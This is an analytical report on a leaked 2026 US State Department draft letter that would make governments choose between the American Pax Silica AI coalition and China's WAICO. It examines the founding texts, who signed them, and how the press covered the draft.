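# The August 2026 US draft letter asking 35 governments to choose between the American and Chinese AI coalitions

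## The US and Chinese AI groupings before the letter

On 14 August 2026, Reuters reported that the US State Department had drafted a letter asking 35 governments to choose between an American and a Chinese grouping on artificial intelligence (AI). The American grouping is Pax Silica, a coalition for securing AI supply chains. According to the Reuters text carried by The Jerusalem Post, the draft rules out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives". Reuters and a US official took this phrase to mean the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries had founded in Shanghai four weeks before the report. Reuters could not determine when Washington meant to send the letter, or whether officials would change it first.

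### What AI is made from

Making an AI model takes heavy industry. Developers train a large model on thousands of specialised chips, often for months, and then need more chips to run it for users. The chips sit in data centres, halls of servers that can draw as much power as a city. The factories that make the chips depend on extremely precise machines, and both the factories and the machines depend on mined and refined metals. This whole chain, from mines and power stations to the finished application, is usually called the AI stack. A shortage low in the stack delays everything above it, which is why The Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* treats control of the chain as a matter of national power as well as trade.

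No country supplies the whole AI stack alone. The United States and its allies are strongest in the upper and middle layers. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build the leading proprietary models, and American firms design most of the chips that train them. Chip manufacturing is spread across several countries. The Dutch company ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon, Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea also have large chip industries.

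China is strongest near the bottom, in critical minerals, which chips, batteries and other advanced products need and few countries supply. Byrappa, Buzna and Kovats (2026), writing for a Hungarian foreign-policy institute, point above all to China's hold over rare earths, a family of metals used in magnets and electronics, and over their refining. Manufacturers cannot use ore until someone has separated and purified the metal, so a new mine in Australia or Kazakhstan does little for a buyer if the nearest refinery is still Chinese. Byrappa and colleagues call this the "refinery bottleneck" and count it among the main structural weaknesses of the American plan.

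Each side has used its strong layer against the other. China withheld critical minerals in retaliation during the tariff war that President Trump started in 2025, according to Reuters. The United States has used export controls, which forbid companies to sell a particular technology abroad or require them to get a licence first. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* traces the current controls from a 2018 law, which closed gaps in the rules for AI and advanced chips, to the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on selling such chips and the equipment for making them. Washington coordinated the 2022 restrictions with the Netherlands and Japan because a ban on American machines achieves much less if Chinese buyers can order Dutch or Japanese ones.

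Models are the layer where the American lead is hardest to protect in this way. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own servers and sell access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, and run it themselves. A developer in Nairobi or Almaty who has downloaded a Chinese open-weight model can keep using it without permission from its maker or any government. By the time of the August report, such Chinese models had gained quickly on the proprietary American systems, and Beijing had made them part of its diplomacy. In July, the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) carried a promise that China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world. It is uncertain how far the promise will hold, because Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering limiting overseas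 access to some of its leading models for national security reasons.

### How Pax Silica began and grew

The United States had tried to organise its partners around parts of this chain before. The Atlantic Council divides the earlier efforts into a "protect" track of export controls and investment limits, and a "promote" track of partnerships on minerals, networks and chip production. The two tracks conflicted. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore, all in the second tier, objected to being kept a generation behind the frontier. The Trump administration withdrew the framework, and all three countries later signed up to its replacement.

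The replacement was Pax Silica, a coalition formed on 12 December 2025, when the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration at a summit in Washington. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025) reproduces the full text, which covers almost the entire AI stack, from energy and mineral refining to frontier models and applications. Earlier schemes had each covered one layer, so a country could be a favoured partner for minerals and a less favoured one for chips.

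The official in charge is Jacob Helberg, who became Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs in October 2025. He had advised the chief executive of the data company Palantir, served on a congressional commission on China, and campaigned for the 2024 law that required TikTok to be sold or banned. His office also handles money for the coalition. The US State Department's *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project*, a notice inviting grant applications, names the office as the body running "Pax Silica Programming".

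Helberg compared the new group to the G7 in remarks to Politico that Asia Times quoted. He said its members could together "block China's Belt and Road Initiative", Beijing's programme of building and financing infrastructure abroad, by keeping China from buying ports, highways and other transport links. In February 2026 he told a congressional committee that the question was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and who would have to depend on them, New India Abroad reported.

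The Declaration itself is milder. It does not name China, and its signatories speak of reducing "excessive dependencies" and dealing with unfair trade practices. Some governments could therefore sign it as industrial policy without joining Washington's rivalry with China. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), for instance, presents the EU's signature in terms of supply-chain security, business opportunity and Europe's "tech sovereignty". The Atlantic Council noted in spring 2026 that views on China differed within the Trump administration and that the coalition might still settle on a different stance. It expected the choice to affect how willing some partners were to take part. The August draft reads like an attempt to commit the coalition to a harder line on China.

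At first the coalition chose members for what they could contribute. MeriTalk reported that Qatar became the eighth signatory in January 2026. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates brought energy and state investment funds, India brought engineers and some mineral processing, and Sweden brought its makers of 5G equipment. When Norway joined in May, Helberg said it was attractive for its mineral reserves and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest (Banjo, 2026, *US to announce Norway's inclusion in Pax Silica group*).

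The coalition grew faster in June. Nine new parties joined at a Washington summit on 25 June, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). Many of that month's new members were Latin American, including Chile, Argentina, Panama and Paraguay. Kazakhstan also joined, becoming the first member from Central Asia. The coalition had a practical reason to expand. When it had eleven signatories, the Atlantic Council warned that Australia and India alone could not meet its need for minerals. But several of the new members also do a great deal of business with China, and a coalition that wants their minerals has to accept those ties. This growth helped create the problem that the draft letter addresses.

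*Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, counted 25 signatories by August, which fits the "about two dozen" in the Reuters report. Other counts differ by one or two, probably because some include the European Union as a separate member, or the Netherlands, which had taken part from the start without signing the Pax Silica Declaration. Taiwan, which like the Netherlands is among the most important places for making advanced chips, was also a non-signing partner.

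In June 2026, 35 countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement, an American text about spreading access to AI and building the infrastructure for it. This statement is separate from the Declaration. The draft letter is addressed to these 35 countries, some of which had never joined Pax Silica.

### How China proposed and founded WAICO

The Chinese project is older, at least as a proposal. On 26 July 2025 Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, with a speech on the fragmented governance of AI, and his government proposed a new international organization to address it. Three days earlier the Trump administration had published its own AI strategy, built on exports and alliances. A consultant quoted in Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025) said China wanted to "stick to multilateralism" while the United States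 was "building its own camp".

Beijing gave the organization three jobs. It would help countries cooperate on innovation, partly by removing barriers to the movement of talent, data and technology. It would also help developing countries build their own AI capacity and bring national rules and technical standards closer together. Chinese officials described it as a supplement to the United Nations, open to any country, with each member free to develop AI in its own way.

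That agenda overlaps only slightly with Pax Silica's. The American project centers on mineral refining, chip factories and investment screening, none of which is among the three jobs, and the Declaration does not mention aid to poorer countries. The two agendas come closest to a direct clash over technology and standards, where the issue is whose models and equipment a developing country adopts and whose technical rules it then follows. A government could plausibly see the two memberships as serving different purposes, but the word "duplicative" in the draft presupposes that they serve the same one.

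Little about the plan was public for most of a year. In June 2026 the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that China was speeding up the work, and on 16 July Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Laos, and that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister also signed, three weeks after the Washington summit at which the United States had welcomed new members to Pax Silica.

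### A declaration and a treaty

The two groupings are based on different kinds of documents. The Pax Silica Declaration is non-binding, so a government that signs it states a political intention but takes on no duty under international law. Its wording reflects this, as the signatories "affirm", "recognize", "encourage" and "endeavor". They set up no secretariat, budget, voting rule or procedure for leaving.

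The WAICO agreement is a treaty, meaning a written agreement that states accept as binding under international law, and it creates a lasting organization with a seat, a staff and rules for its members. Usually a government signs a treaty first and ratifies it after getting whatever approval its constitution requires, and the treaty takes effect once enough governments have ratified it. The Chinese foreign ministry describes WAICO as an "independent intergovernmental international organization" with its headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese official sources use the word "agreement" and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* uses "treaty", but the choice of word makes no legal difference.

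For a government that has signed both texts, the American objection is political, because a non-binding declaration cannot legally forbid membership in anything. Washington's influence over its partners comes from what it can offer or withhold. Members of Pax Silica have access to shared investment opportunities in AI projects. The Atlantic Council also mentions "concierge" help with buying American AI products, though it found that foreign companies appeared unable to join the consortia that the US government is assembling to export them. Leaving WAICO could mean withdrawing from a treaty, or at least abandoning a signature given in public to the Chinese foreign minister. On paper, a government could drop the American commitment more easily than the Chinese one.

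### Timeline, July 2025 to August 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July 2025 | The Trump administration publishes its AI strategy |
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes WAICO at the World AI Conference in Shanghai |
| 12 December 2025 | Seven governments sign the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington |
| January 2026 | Qatar and the United Arab Emirates sign the Declaration |
| 20 February 2026 | India signs |
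| March to May 2026 | Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway sign |
| June 2026 | The European Union signs; nine new parties join at the Washington summit of 25 June; 35 countries sign the AI Opportunity Statement |
| 16 July 2026 | 29 countries sign the WAICO agreement in Shanghai |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy signs the Pax Silica Declaration |
| 14 August 2026 | Reuters reports on the draft letter, a date given in The Next Web's *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* |

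*State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extended the term "super intelligence" to the whole department in October 2026, with exceptions for legal language and historical records. Searches for later American documents may therefore need to include both "super intelligence" and "AI".

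## What Reuters reported about the draft letter

The public knows the wording of the draft letter only through one news story, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (Martina, 2026), which Reuters published from Washington on 14 August 2026. Its two sources were an internal State Department draft that Reuters had reviewed and a US official who spoke anonymously. The draft was undated and addressed to the 35 governments that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June.

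Reuters did not publish the draft. It quoted 43 words in three excerpts, and outsiders cannot tell what came between them. Reuters also did not say how it obtained the document. The official may have supplied it, in which case the document and the official should be counted as one source.

The official asked for anonymity because internal discussions were still going on, which suggests that the government had not settled its position. The leaked draft is good evidence that someone in the department wrote these words, and at least one official was ready to defend them. It is much weaker evidence that the Secretary of State or the White House had agreed to them.

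### The words of the draft

Most outlets quoted the maxim "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." It commits Washington to very little. Taken literally, it would count against nearly all governments, because they belong to several international groupings.

The draft letter went further by describing a government's signature as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment". The non-binding *Pax Silica Declaration* has no clause about joining other organizations. The closest passage is about protecting sensitive technology and infrastructure "from undue access, influence, or control". By calling the signature a commitment, Washington would be asserting a duty of loyalty that the signatories never put in writing. The United States also signed the Declaration, which promises to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. A partner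 told that its signature is a commitment could reasonably ask whether Washington considers itself equally bound by that promise.

The drafters then urge governments to "choose deliberately". This is the only request in the quoted passages, which include no deadline or instructions for replying. They also include no guidance for governments that have already signed both the Declaration and the WAICO agreement.

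The drafters demanded exclusivity in one sentence. They wrote that "it", presumably a government's signature of the Declaration, "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives", and limited this to initiatives "whose expectations conflict with our own". On a close reading, the other initiative must both duplicate Pax Silica and conflict with it, and a dual member could argue that WAICO does neither. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) points out that Kazakhstan's published summary of the WAICO agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, computing access, procurement or controlled technology, where a conflict would be most likely. The quoted words do not specify who would decide such a dispute.

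This sentence is also the riskiest for Washington. If the State Department sent it and a government ignored it, the department would have to act or appear to have been bluffing. The obvious test case was Kazakhstan, the only known member of both coalitions and a country whose minerals Washington wanted.

The threat in the quotations is less explicit than the headline suggests. Reuters wrote in its opening paragraph that countries "will be excluded" from the coalition if they also join Beijing's framework, and attributed this to the official and the draft together. The 43 quoted words don't mention exclusion or who would carry it out. Reuters saw the draft, which may contain an explicit threat, but its readers have only the statement that the two memberships are incompatible. That leaves open whether Washington would remove a country that joined both, wait for it to withdraw, or take its signature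 less seriously.

### The official's explanation and Reuters's interpretation

Reuters noted that the draft letter did not specifically mention China, and none of the quoted passages mentions WAICO. The anonymous official said the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways", and that it was difficult to see how a country could be a credible partner in one technology ecosystem while joining "an initiative designed by China to advance a competing vision for AI". That remark leaves little doubt that "duplicative initiatives" refers to WAICO. Washington may have left out the name so that it could deny singling out China, or so that the same rule would cover any initiative Beijing founds later.

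The official's "difficult to see", a judgment about credibility, is a little softer than the draft's "cannot be held alongside", which is a rule. The official also spoke of "trusted partners", the Declaration's term for those who are to get access to technology. The Declaration has no procedure for expulsion, but American officials could exclude a dual member in practice by leaving its name on the list and no longer treating it as trusted when they hand out projects and chips. That is an inference from the official's wording, but this approach fits a loose coalition better than formal removal does.

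Reuters wrote that by pressing countries to choose, the United States "hopes to starve China of resources" in the race to build the most advanced AI. It did not attribute this claim to the draft or to the official. The claim may come from background conversations or from the reporter's own reading of American policy.

The evidence for that reading is mixed. When Pax Silica began in December 2025, the State Department spokesperson's office said it was "not about isolating others", in a statement that LatestLY carried. But Helberg spoke openly of "denying China" assets in remarks to Politico about the Belt and Road, which Gizmodo also quoted. So Reuters probably described some officials' aims correctly, but the letter might not achieve them. A government that left WAICO could still let its mines sell to Chinese buyers, and the quoted passages contain no request to stop such sales. China would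 lose a member of its organization and perhaps some influence over technical standards, but it would not lose any ore.

### Recipients with no membership to lose

The rule in the draft letter applies to governments that have signed the Pax Silica Declaration, but the drafters addressed the letter to the signatories of a different text. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) records that Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed both texts, as separate documents, on the same day.

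The groups also differ in size. At the June summit, Helberg said Pax Silica had 22 signatories and the AI statement had 35, Jewish Insider reported. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, a later article by Bean for the think tank ORF America, gives a higher count for the coalition of 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Even on Bean's figures, at least nine of the 35 addressees were outside the coalition, and the number is higher if any Pax Silica members had not joined the AI statement.

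Governments that signed only the AI Opportunity Statement would not lose access to shared investments by joining WAICO, because they never had the access that Pax Silica members have. Reuters describes them as having "symbolically agreed" on a common purpose and a shared vision. Read literally, the rule does not apply to them, because they have not signed Pax Silica and WAICO membership would not conflict with it.

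Non-members could lose the chance to join later, which is probably the best explanation for why they are on the mailing list. Reuters described them as countries that want to align their AI cooperation with Washington. For them, the letter would set out the terms of entry, and "choose deliberately" makes more sense as advice to a government that has not yet chosen. Alternatively, the full draft may contain a sentence that Reuters did not quote, extending the rule to the AI Opportunity Statement. Even then, it is unclear what a government would lose by leaving a symbolic agreement.

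The value of later entry was uncertain. Bean found few tangible outcomes from Pax Silica after the June summit, and wrote that officials had yet to announce clear partnerships with private companies. In March the State Department had said it intended to put $250 million of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund. As late as November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), public records did not show how much of that money Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. This uncertainty weakened the threat of exclusion from the fund.

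The United States was also offering some of the coalition's benefits to non-members. On 12 August, two days before the Reuters story, the State Department invited bids for a cargo-verification system that would use AI to assess shipments, starting in Panama. Bean notes that the plans for its second phase include countries that have not joined Pax Silica, such as Indonesia. Indonesia is a founding signatory of WAICO, so the department was preparing to extend a Pax Silica project to a member of the Chinese organization in the same week that Reuters reported on a draft calling the two incompatible. A strict exclusivity rule would have required the department to change those plans or explain why a project partner is different from a member.

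### Official replies

The State Department told Reuters that it would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". The department avoided confirming that the draft is genuine by saying "purportedly", but it also did not call the draft a fake or disown it as a junior official's work, either of which would have reassured its partners. On balance, the reply is slight evidence that the draft is authentic, but it does not indicate the draft's standing.

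China's embassy in Washington responded as if the letter were clearly aimed at China. A spokesperson told Reuters that China opposes politicizing trade and technology, and that such actions "will only stifle global AI advances". *Pax Silica или WAICO* ("Pax Silica or WAICO", 2026), an article by Azattyq Asia, the Russian-language Central Asian service of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, gives a sharper version of the response, in which the embassy calls on Washington to stop sowing discord by urging countries to take sides.

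Kazakhstan's embassy did not respond to Reuters. Azattyq Asia reported on 7 September that neither Astana nor Washington had yet commented.

### How later coverage hardened the draft

Reuters wrote that the United States "is preparing to tell" its partners to choose, and said that the sending date and final wording were unknown. Other outlets that reused the story were less careful. The Taipei Times printed most of the Reuters text but left out the sentence about timing and amendment, keeping only the remark that the draft was undated. The Jerusalem Post kept the caveat, but its page title, *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, presented a possible policy as a flat prohibition.

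Other coverage made the draft sound more forceful. The Next Web's *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* called it an "ultimatum" and a "loyalty test", and said belonging to both camps was "no longer an option". It mentioned only in the last paragraph that officials might soften the text. A second Next Web article correctly noted that the draft was undated and unconfirmed, but then referred to the 35 governments as "now receiving the letter".

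The change went furthest in Fortune's technology newsletter. Lazarus (2026) described the letter as a draft, but the headline, *Washington tells allies to pick a side in the AI race*, presents the demand as already made. She also wrote that the move is "explicitly designed" to starve China of chips, AI models and critical minerals, where Reuters had written only "resources". The list seems to come from another sentence in the Reuters story, about goods for which Pax Silica members want to depend less on adversaries. Combining the two sentences makes China the one that depends on others for these goods. The newsletter also presents a Reuters reporter's unattributed interpretation as the letter's declared purpose, although the letter doesn't mention China in any part that outsiders have seen.

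*Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives*, Yelgeldina's article for the Kazakh outlet Orda, wrongly dates the draft to June, when governments signed the AI Opportunity Statement. A June draft would have come before WAICO existed and before Kazakhstan had signed both texts, so it could not have been a reaction to either event.

Outlook Business, by contrast, softened Reuters' wording, writing that countries "could lose access" to the coalition instead of "will be excluded". The weaker wording is arguably closer to the evidence, since the quoted passages contain no explicit threat.

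### What happened to the letter

As of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that the State Department had sent, amended or dropped the letter. In mid-August, bne IntelliNews' *Washington may force Kazakhstan to choose between competing US, China AI alliances* reported that it had not been sent and could still be changed. The Times of Central Asia wrote on 21 August that the department had not publicly adopted the draft's position. The most recent update from any of these outlets came on 7 September, when Azattyq Asia described the letter as "not yet sent". It named no source for this and may have been repeating what Reuters knew in August.

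News searches from October to early December return no report that any version of the letter was sent. If the exclusivity demand had become settled policy, it might well have appeared at the retreat that Helberg convened in San Francisco in November. The United States and nine partners signed a further declaration there on 15 November, on protecting AI technology and infrastructure. The commitments that Maxwell (2026) lists in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* include five working groups and joint efforts against economic coercion, but no bar on joining other organizations. According to Bureaucracy Times, the declaration does not name China. Kazakhstan did not sign it, but this is no sign of punishment, because most other Pax Silica members did not sign either.

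Chinese state media attacked the new declaration without mentioning the letter. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". A letter telling 35 governments to stay out of a Chinese organization would have supported that complaint far better, so its absence is slight evidence that Beijing knew of no sent version. A letter to 35 governments would also have been hard to keep secret, since several had reasons to object in public. The State Department probably had not sent the letter to all 35 in the form that Reuters saw. However, this conclusion rests on the lack of public mentions, and a revised letter to a few governments might never have become public.

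If officials wanted to soften the draft, they could have used a distinction Helberg made in January at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. Asked about countries such as Kazakhstan that stay close to China, he separated minerals from chip manufacturing and said that "different issues raise different levels of sensitivity", according to The Times of Central Asia. A letter based on that distinction could have let a mineral supplier stay in Pax Silica but kept it out of the most sensitive projects.

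American diplomats may also have delivered the message in person. Azattyq Asia, citing the news site Cronos.Asia, reported that Paul Kapur, the US assistant secretary of state for South and Central Asian affairs, visited Astana in late August and expressed concern that Kazakhstan was taking part in two "mutually exclusive" initiatives. The account is second-hand, and Azattyq Asia could not say how the Kazakh side replied. If it is accurate, Kazakhstan, the government with the most at stake, heard the draft's central argument from a senior American official about two weeks after the leak.

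## What the 35 governments signed in June 2026

The draft letter's intended recipients had signed the AI Opportunity Statement at the second Pax Silica summit, which the State Department held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. The department also admitted new members to Pax Silica that week, and many news reports treated the two events as one. The events involved texts with different content and signatories, and neither text contains the rule that the department drafted later that summer.

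### The Washington summit

Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, opened the summit by calling this century's technologies "too consequential to be left vulnerable to coercive policies and markets", according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). He said trusted partners are stronger together than any centrally planned economy. Helberg chaired the discussions. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, also took part, and companies joined some sessions, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second “Pax Silica Summit”* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

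The governments sent signatories of very different rank. Kazakhstan sent its deputy prime minister. The deputy head of Estonia's Washington embassy signed for Estonia, according to the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026). Bahrain's ambassador signed for his country, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). Some governments probably saw the AI Opportunity Statement as a routine expression of goodwill, though the signatories' rank is weak evidence of this because embassies sign all sorts of documents.

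Helberg said governments "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as quoted in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). He also announced several projects, including a cargo-clearance system called PaxPass and a training program with Stanford University.

### The AI Opportunity Statement, clause by clause

Japan publishes the text as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It is about a page long, with two opening paragraphs, three priorities and a short closing. In the opening, the signatories affirm "a common commitment to the principles of trusted partnership and technological progress". They then describe minerals, energy, computing power and chip manufacturing as the physical backbone of AI.

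The first priority is pro-innovation regulation. The signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" that advance technology and promote investment, and they "aim to champion" a regulatory environment that favors growth. They don't name any law to repeal or set a date. Even a government with a strict AI law could sign this by arguing that clear rules attract investors.

American officials and some reporters gave the clause more force than its wording supports. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarizes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations", a contrast missing from the original. Helberg promotes "innovation sovereignty". According to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica*, he contrasts this with the "digital sovereignty" favored in some multilateral forums, which he thinks could lead to "synchronized mediocrity".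 His example was the Global Digital Compact, a United Nations agreement. Neither of his phrases appears in the Statement, and some signatories would probably have objected to them.

The second priority is broad cooperation on AI. The signatories "plan to deepen cooperation" on supply chains, including joint research on energy, critical minerals, skilled workforces and semiconductors. They "will also explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries. This is the only sentence in the Statement that uses the word "will", and in it the signatories promise only to explore. The sentence also doesn't make clear whose AI stack "our" refers to. Washington presumably meant its own export program, but a South Korean or Emirati official could read the sentence as an opening for Korean chips or Emirati data centers. The Atlantic Council's finding that foreign companies appeared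 unable to join the American export consortia makes that broader reading less plausible.

The third priority, mobilizing private industry, is worded even more softly. The signatories "seek to foster" an environment in which companies lead, "endeavor to facilitate" cross-border venture capital, and "intend to work together to enable" investment in data centers and wider access to computing power. They also want to advance trusted AI models, "including both open and closed-source models".

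That last phrase matters to the contest with China because freely downloadable models were a strong point of Beijing's offer to developing countries. A signatory that runs its public services on a Chinese open-weight model can point out that it endorsed open models in a text Washington wrote. American officials could answer that the sentence covers only "trusted" models. Both sides would have a case, because the signatories use the word "trusted" six times and never define it.

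In the closing paragraph, the signatories "aspire to build an AI future" that serves their peoples. They never "agree" or "undertake" to do anything, the verbs one would expect in a text meant to be binding.

Some press coverage described the Statement inaccurately. Ecoportal's *EE. UU. publica los primeros resultados de la cumbre Pax Silica 2026* (2026) reported that it requires stronger protection of trade routes against foreign adversaries, but the Statement has no passage about trade routes and does not mention adversaries.

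### The Pax Silica Declaration

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is about the same length and commits its signatories to nearly as little. The *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, called it non-binding two days after the first signing, and there is no sign that the US government objected.

The signatories open by affirming a "shared commitment to advance mutual prosperity, technological progress, and economic security". They encourage partnerships along the AI stack and trust private industry to carry them out. So far, this is close to the AI Opportunity Statement.

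The Declaration is tougher on trade and security. Its signatories want to protect private investment from the "market distortions of overcapacity and unfair dumping practices". Overcapacity means building more factories than the market can support, and dumping means selling abroad below a fair price. Western governments regularly make both complaints about Chinese industry. The signatories also intend to strengthen national security cooperation, "including taking complementary actions as appropriate". The AI Opportunity Statement keeps only a mention of "fair competition" from all this, so governments that signed the Statement alone have not endorsed even the Declaration's indirect criticism of China.

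Neither text names China or has a clause about joining other organizations. The draft letter's claim that a signature is "a commitment" has to rest on passages about prosperity and partnership. The closest thing to a restriction is the Declaration's passage on protecting sensitive technology, where the signatories support only "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies". The word "respective" means that each government enforces its own existing rules, so this wording doesn't change a country's laws if they allow membership in a Chinese-led body.

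Washington's better argument rests on the final paragraph, where the signatories say they are pursuing a partnership "to build an economic security order based on trust". An American official could argue that no government can help build two rival orders at once, and that a government that tries has misunderstood what it signed. This is a fair political argument but a weak reading of the text, because the same sentence lists "shared interests" as a foundation of the order, and the members' interests in trade with China differ widely.

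Neither document has a procedure for admitting members, expelling them or settling disputes. The closest wording describes whom the signatories want to work with, namely "trusted partners" and suppliers "committed to fair market practices". Neither document defines these terms or appoints anyone to decide who meets them, so each government decides for itself. In practice the American judgment counts most, because the United States runs the program and has the technology that others want.

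### Who signed

The State Department published the full list of signatories to the AI Opportunity Statement and the names of ten new members of Pax Silica on 26 June, according to MLex. The ten names are Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Ecoportal gave the same names but described them as new signatories of the Statement.

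The ten names help explain the conflicting membership figures. Pax Silica had 14 signatories before June, so the additions brought the total to 24, the figure in The National. Italy signed at the end of July, bringing it to 25, the number ITIF gives for August. Helberg gave a lower count of 22 at the summit, before El Salvador's name appeared, but that still seems to leave out one party, perhaps the European Union or the United States itself. Some later lists also include Paraguay and Portugal as members from June, which does not fit a total of 24.

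Official accounts of the AI Opportunity Statement also differ on the number of signatories. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that "a total of 35 countries and regions, including Japan" had signed. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) says the UAE joined "35 countries", which could mean 35 or 36 in all. Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit*, based on a report by the Emirati state news agency, says it joined "35 other countries", which makes 36.

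The European Union is almost certainly one of the 35. Japan's phrase "countries and regions" and Bean's word "economies" both imply that at least one signatory is not a country. Taiwan is the other possibility, but it endorsed the Declaration's principles in January 2026 through a separate joint statement with the United States, as Focus Taiwan reported, and did not sign the Declaration itself.

It is less clear whether the 35 include the United States. Ecoportal describes the new signatories as signing alongside the United States, which would make it a signatory, but also counts 35 countries in support of the Trump administration, which would put it outside the total. Japan's wording is the most exact and comes from a government that signed, so there were most likely 35 signatories, including both the United States and the European Union. In that case, the draft letter would have at most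 34 foreign recipients, and the "35" in news reports would be the number of signatures on the Statement.

The table covers 26 of the 35 signatories. "Yes" in the second column means a government or a news report names that signatory individually and doesn't confuse the two texts. "Probably" means the signatory belonged to Pax Silica by the end of the summit, and Middle East AI News reports that all members signed.

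| Government | Signed the AI Opportunity Statement | Signed the Pax Silica Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Probably | June 2026 |
| Australia | Probably | December 2025 |
| Bahrain | Yes | No |
| Chile | Probably | June 2026 |
| Costa Rica | Probably | June 2026 |
| El Salvador | Probably | June 2026 |
| Estonia | Yes | No (observer) |
| European Union | Probably | June 2026 |
| Finland | Probably | April 2026 |
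| Germany | Probably | June 2026 |
| Greece | Probably | June 2026 |
| India | Yes | February 2026 |
| Israel | Probably | December 2025 |
| Japan | Yes | December 2025 |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | June 2026 |
| Netherlands | Probably | June 2026 |
| Norway | Probably | May 2026 |
| Panama | Probably | June 2026 |
| Philippines | Probably | April 2026 |
| Qatar | Yes | January 2026 |
| Singapore | Probably | December 2025 |
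| South Korea | Probably | December 2025 |
| Sweden | Probably | March 2026 |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | January 2026 |
| United Kingdom | Probably | December 2025 |
| United States | Probably | December 2025 |

The remaining nine or so are harder to identify because most coverage of the summit gave the total but not the names. Italy, Paraguay and Portugal are plausible candidates. If Pax Silica had 24 members at the end of June and all of them signed the Statement, 11 signatories were outside the coalition, or nine if Paraguay and Portugal had also joined.

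Several outlets missed this distinction. Deccan Chronicle's *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026) reported that 35 countries had joined a US-led supply-chain initiative. Middle East AI News said Pax Silica had 35 members, although it noted in the same article that the coalition had not yet admitted Bahrain. Estonia signed the new text, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called it "the Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence" in a press release that was as much about becoming an observer as about signing. If Estonia saw the Statement as a first step into the coalition, the State Department had some reason to write to all the signatories as if they were members or soon would be.

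### What membership brings

The most concrete offer is money, but most of it had only been announced as of December 2026. The Pax Silica Fund, for which Washington planned $250 million, would also draw on SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates, according to Bean. Bureaucracy Times still called the fund "proposed" on 3 December. A single large AI data center costs billions of dollars, so the American share could do little alone. The fund depends on the private and state investors, two of which are from small countries that also trade heavily with China. If Washington excluded one of those countries, it might lose an investor.

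PaxPass, the cargo-verification system planned for Panama, is further along. Companies that ship valuable AI goods would get approval in advance, and customs would clear trusted shipments faster. Focus Taiwan reported that the United States had "committed" $50 million in foreign assistance to the platform. Bean describes the money as a request to Congress, so it may have been less certain than "committed" suggests. His figure is $50 billion, evidently a slip for million. The department was still inviting bids in August, so it is unlikely to have spent much by the time Reuters reported on the letter. Bean also points out that tracking cargo in real time could help enforce export controls. PaxPass would then benefit Washington as well as its partners, which would give some partners a reason to hesitate.

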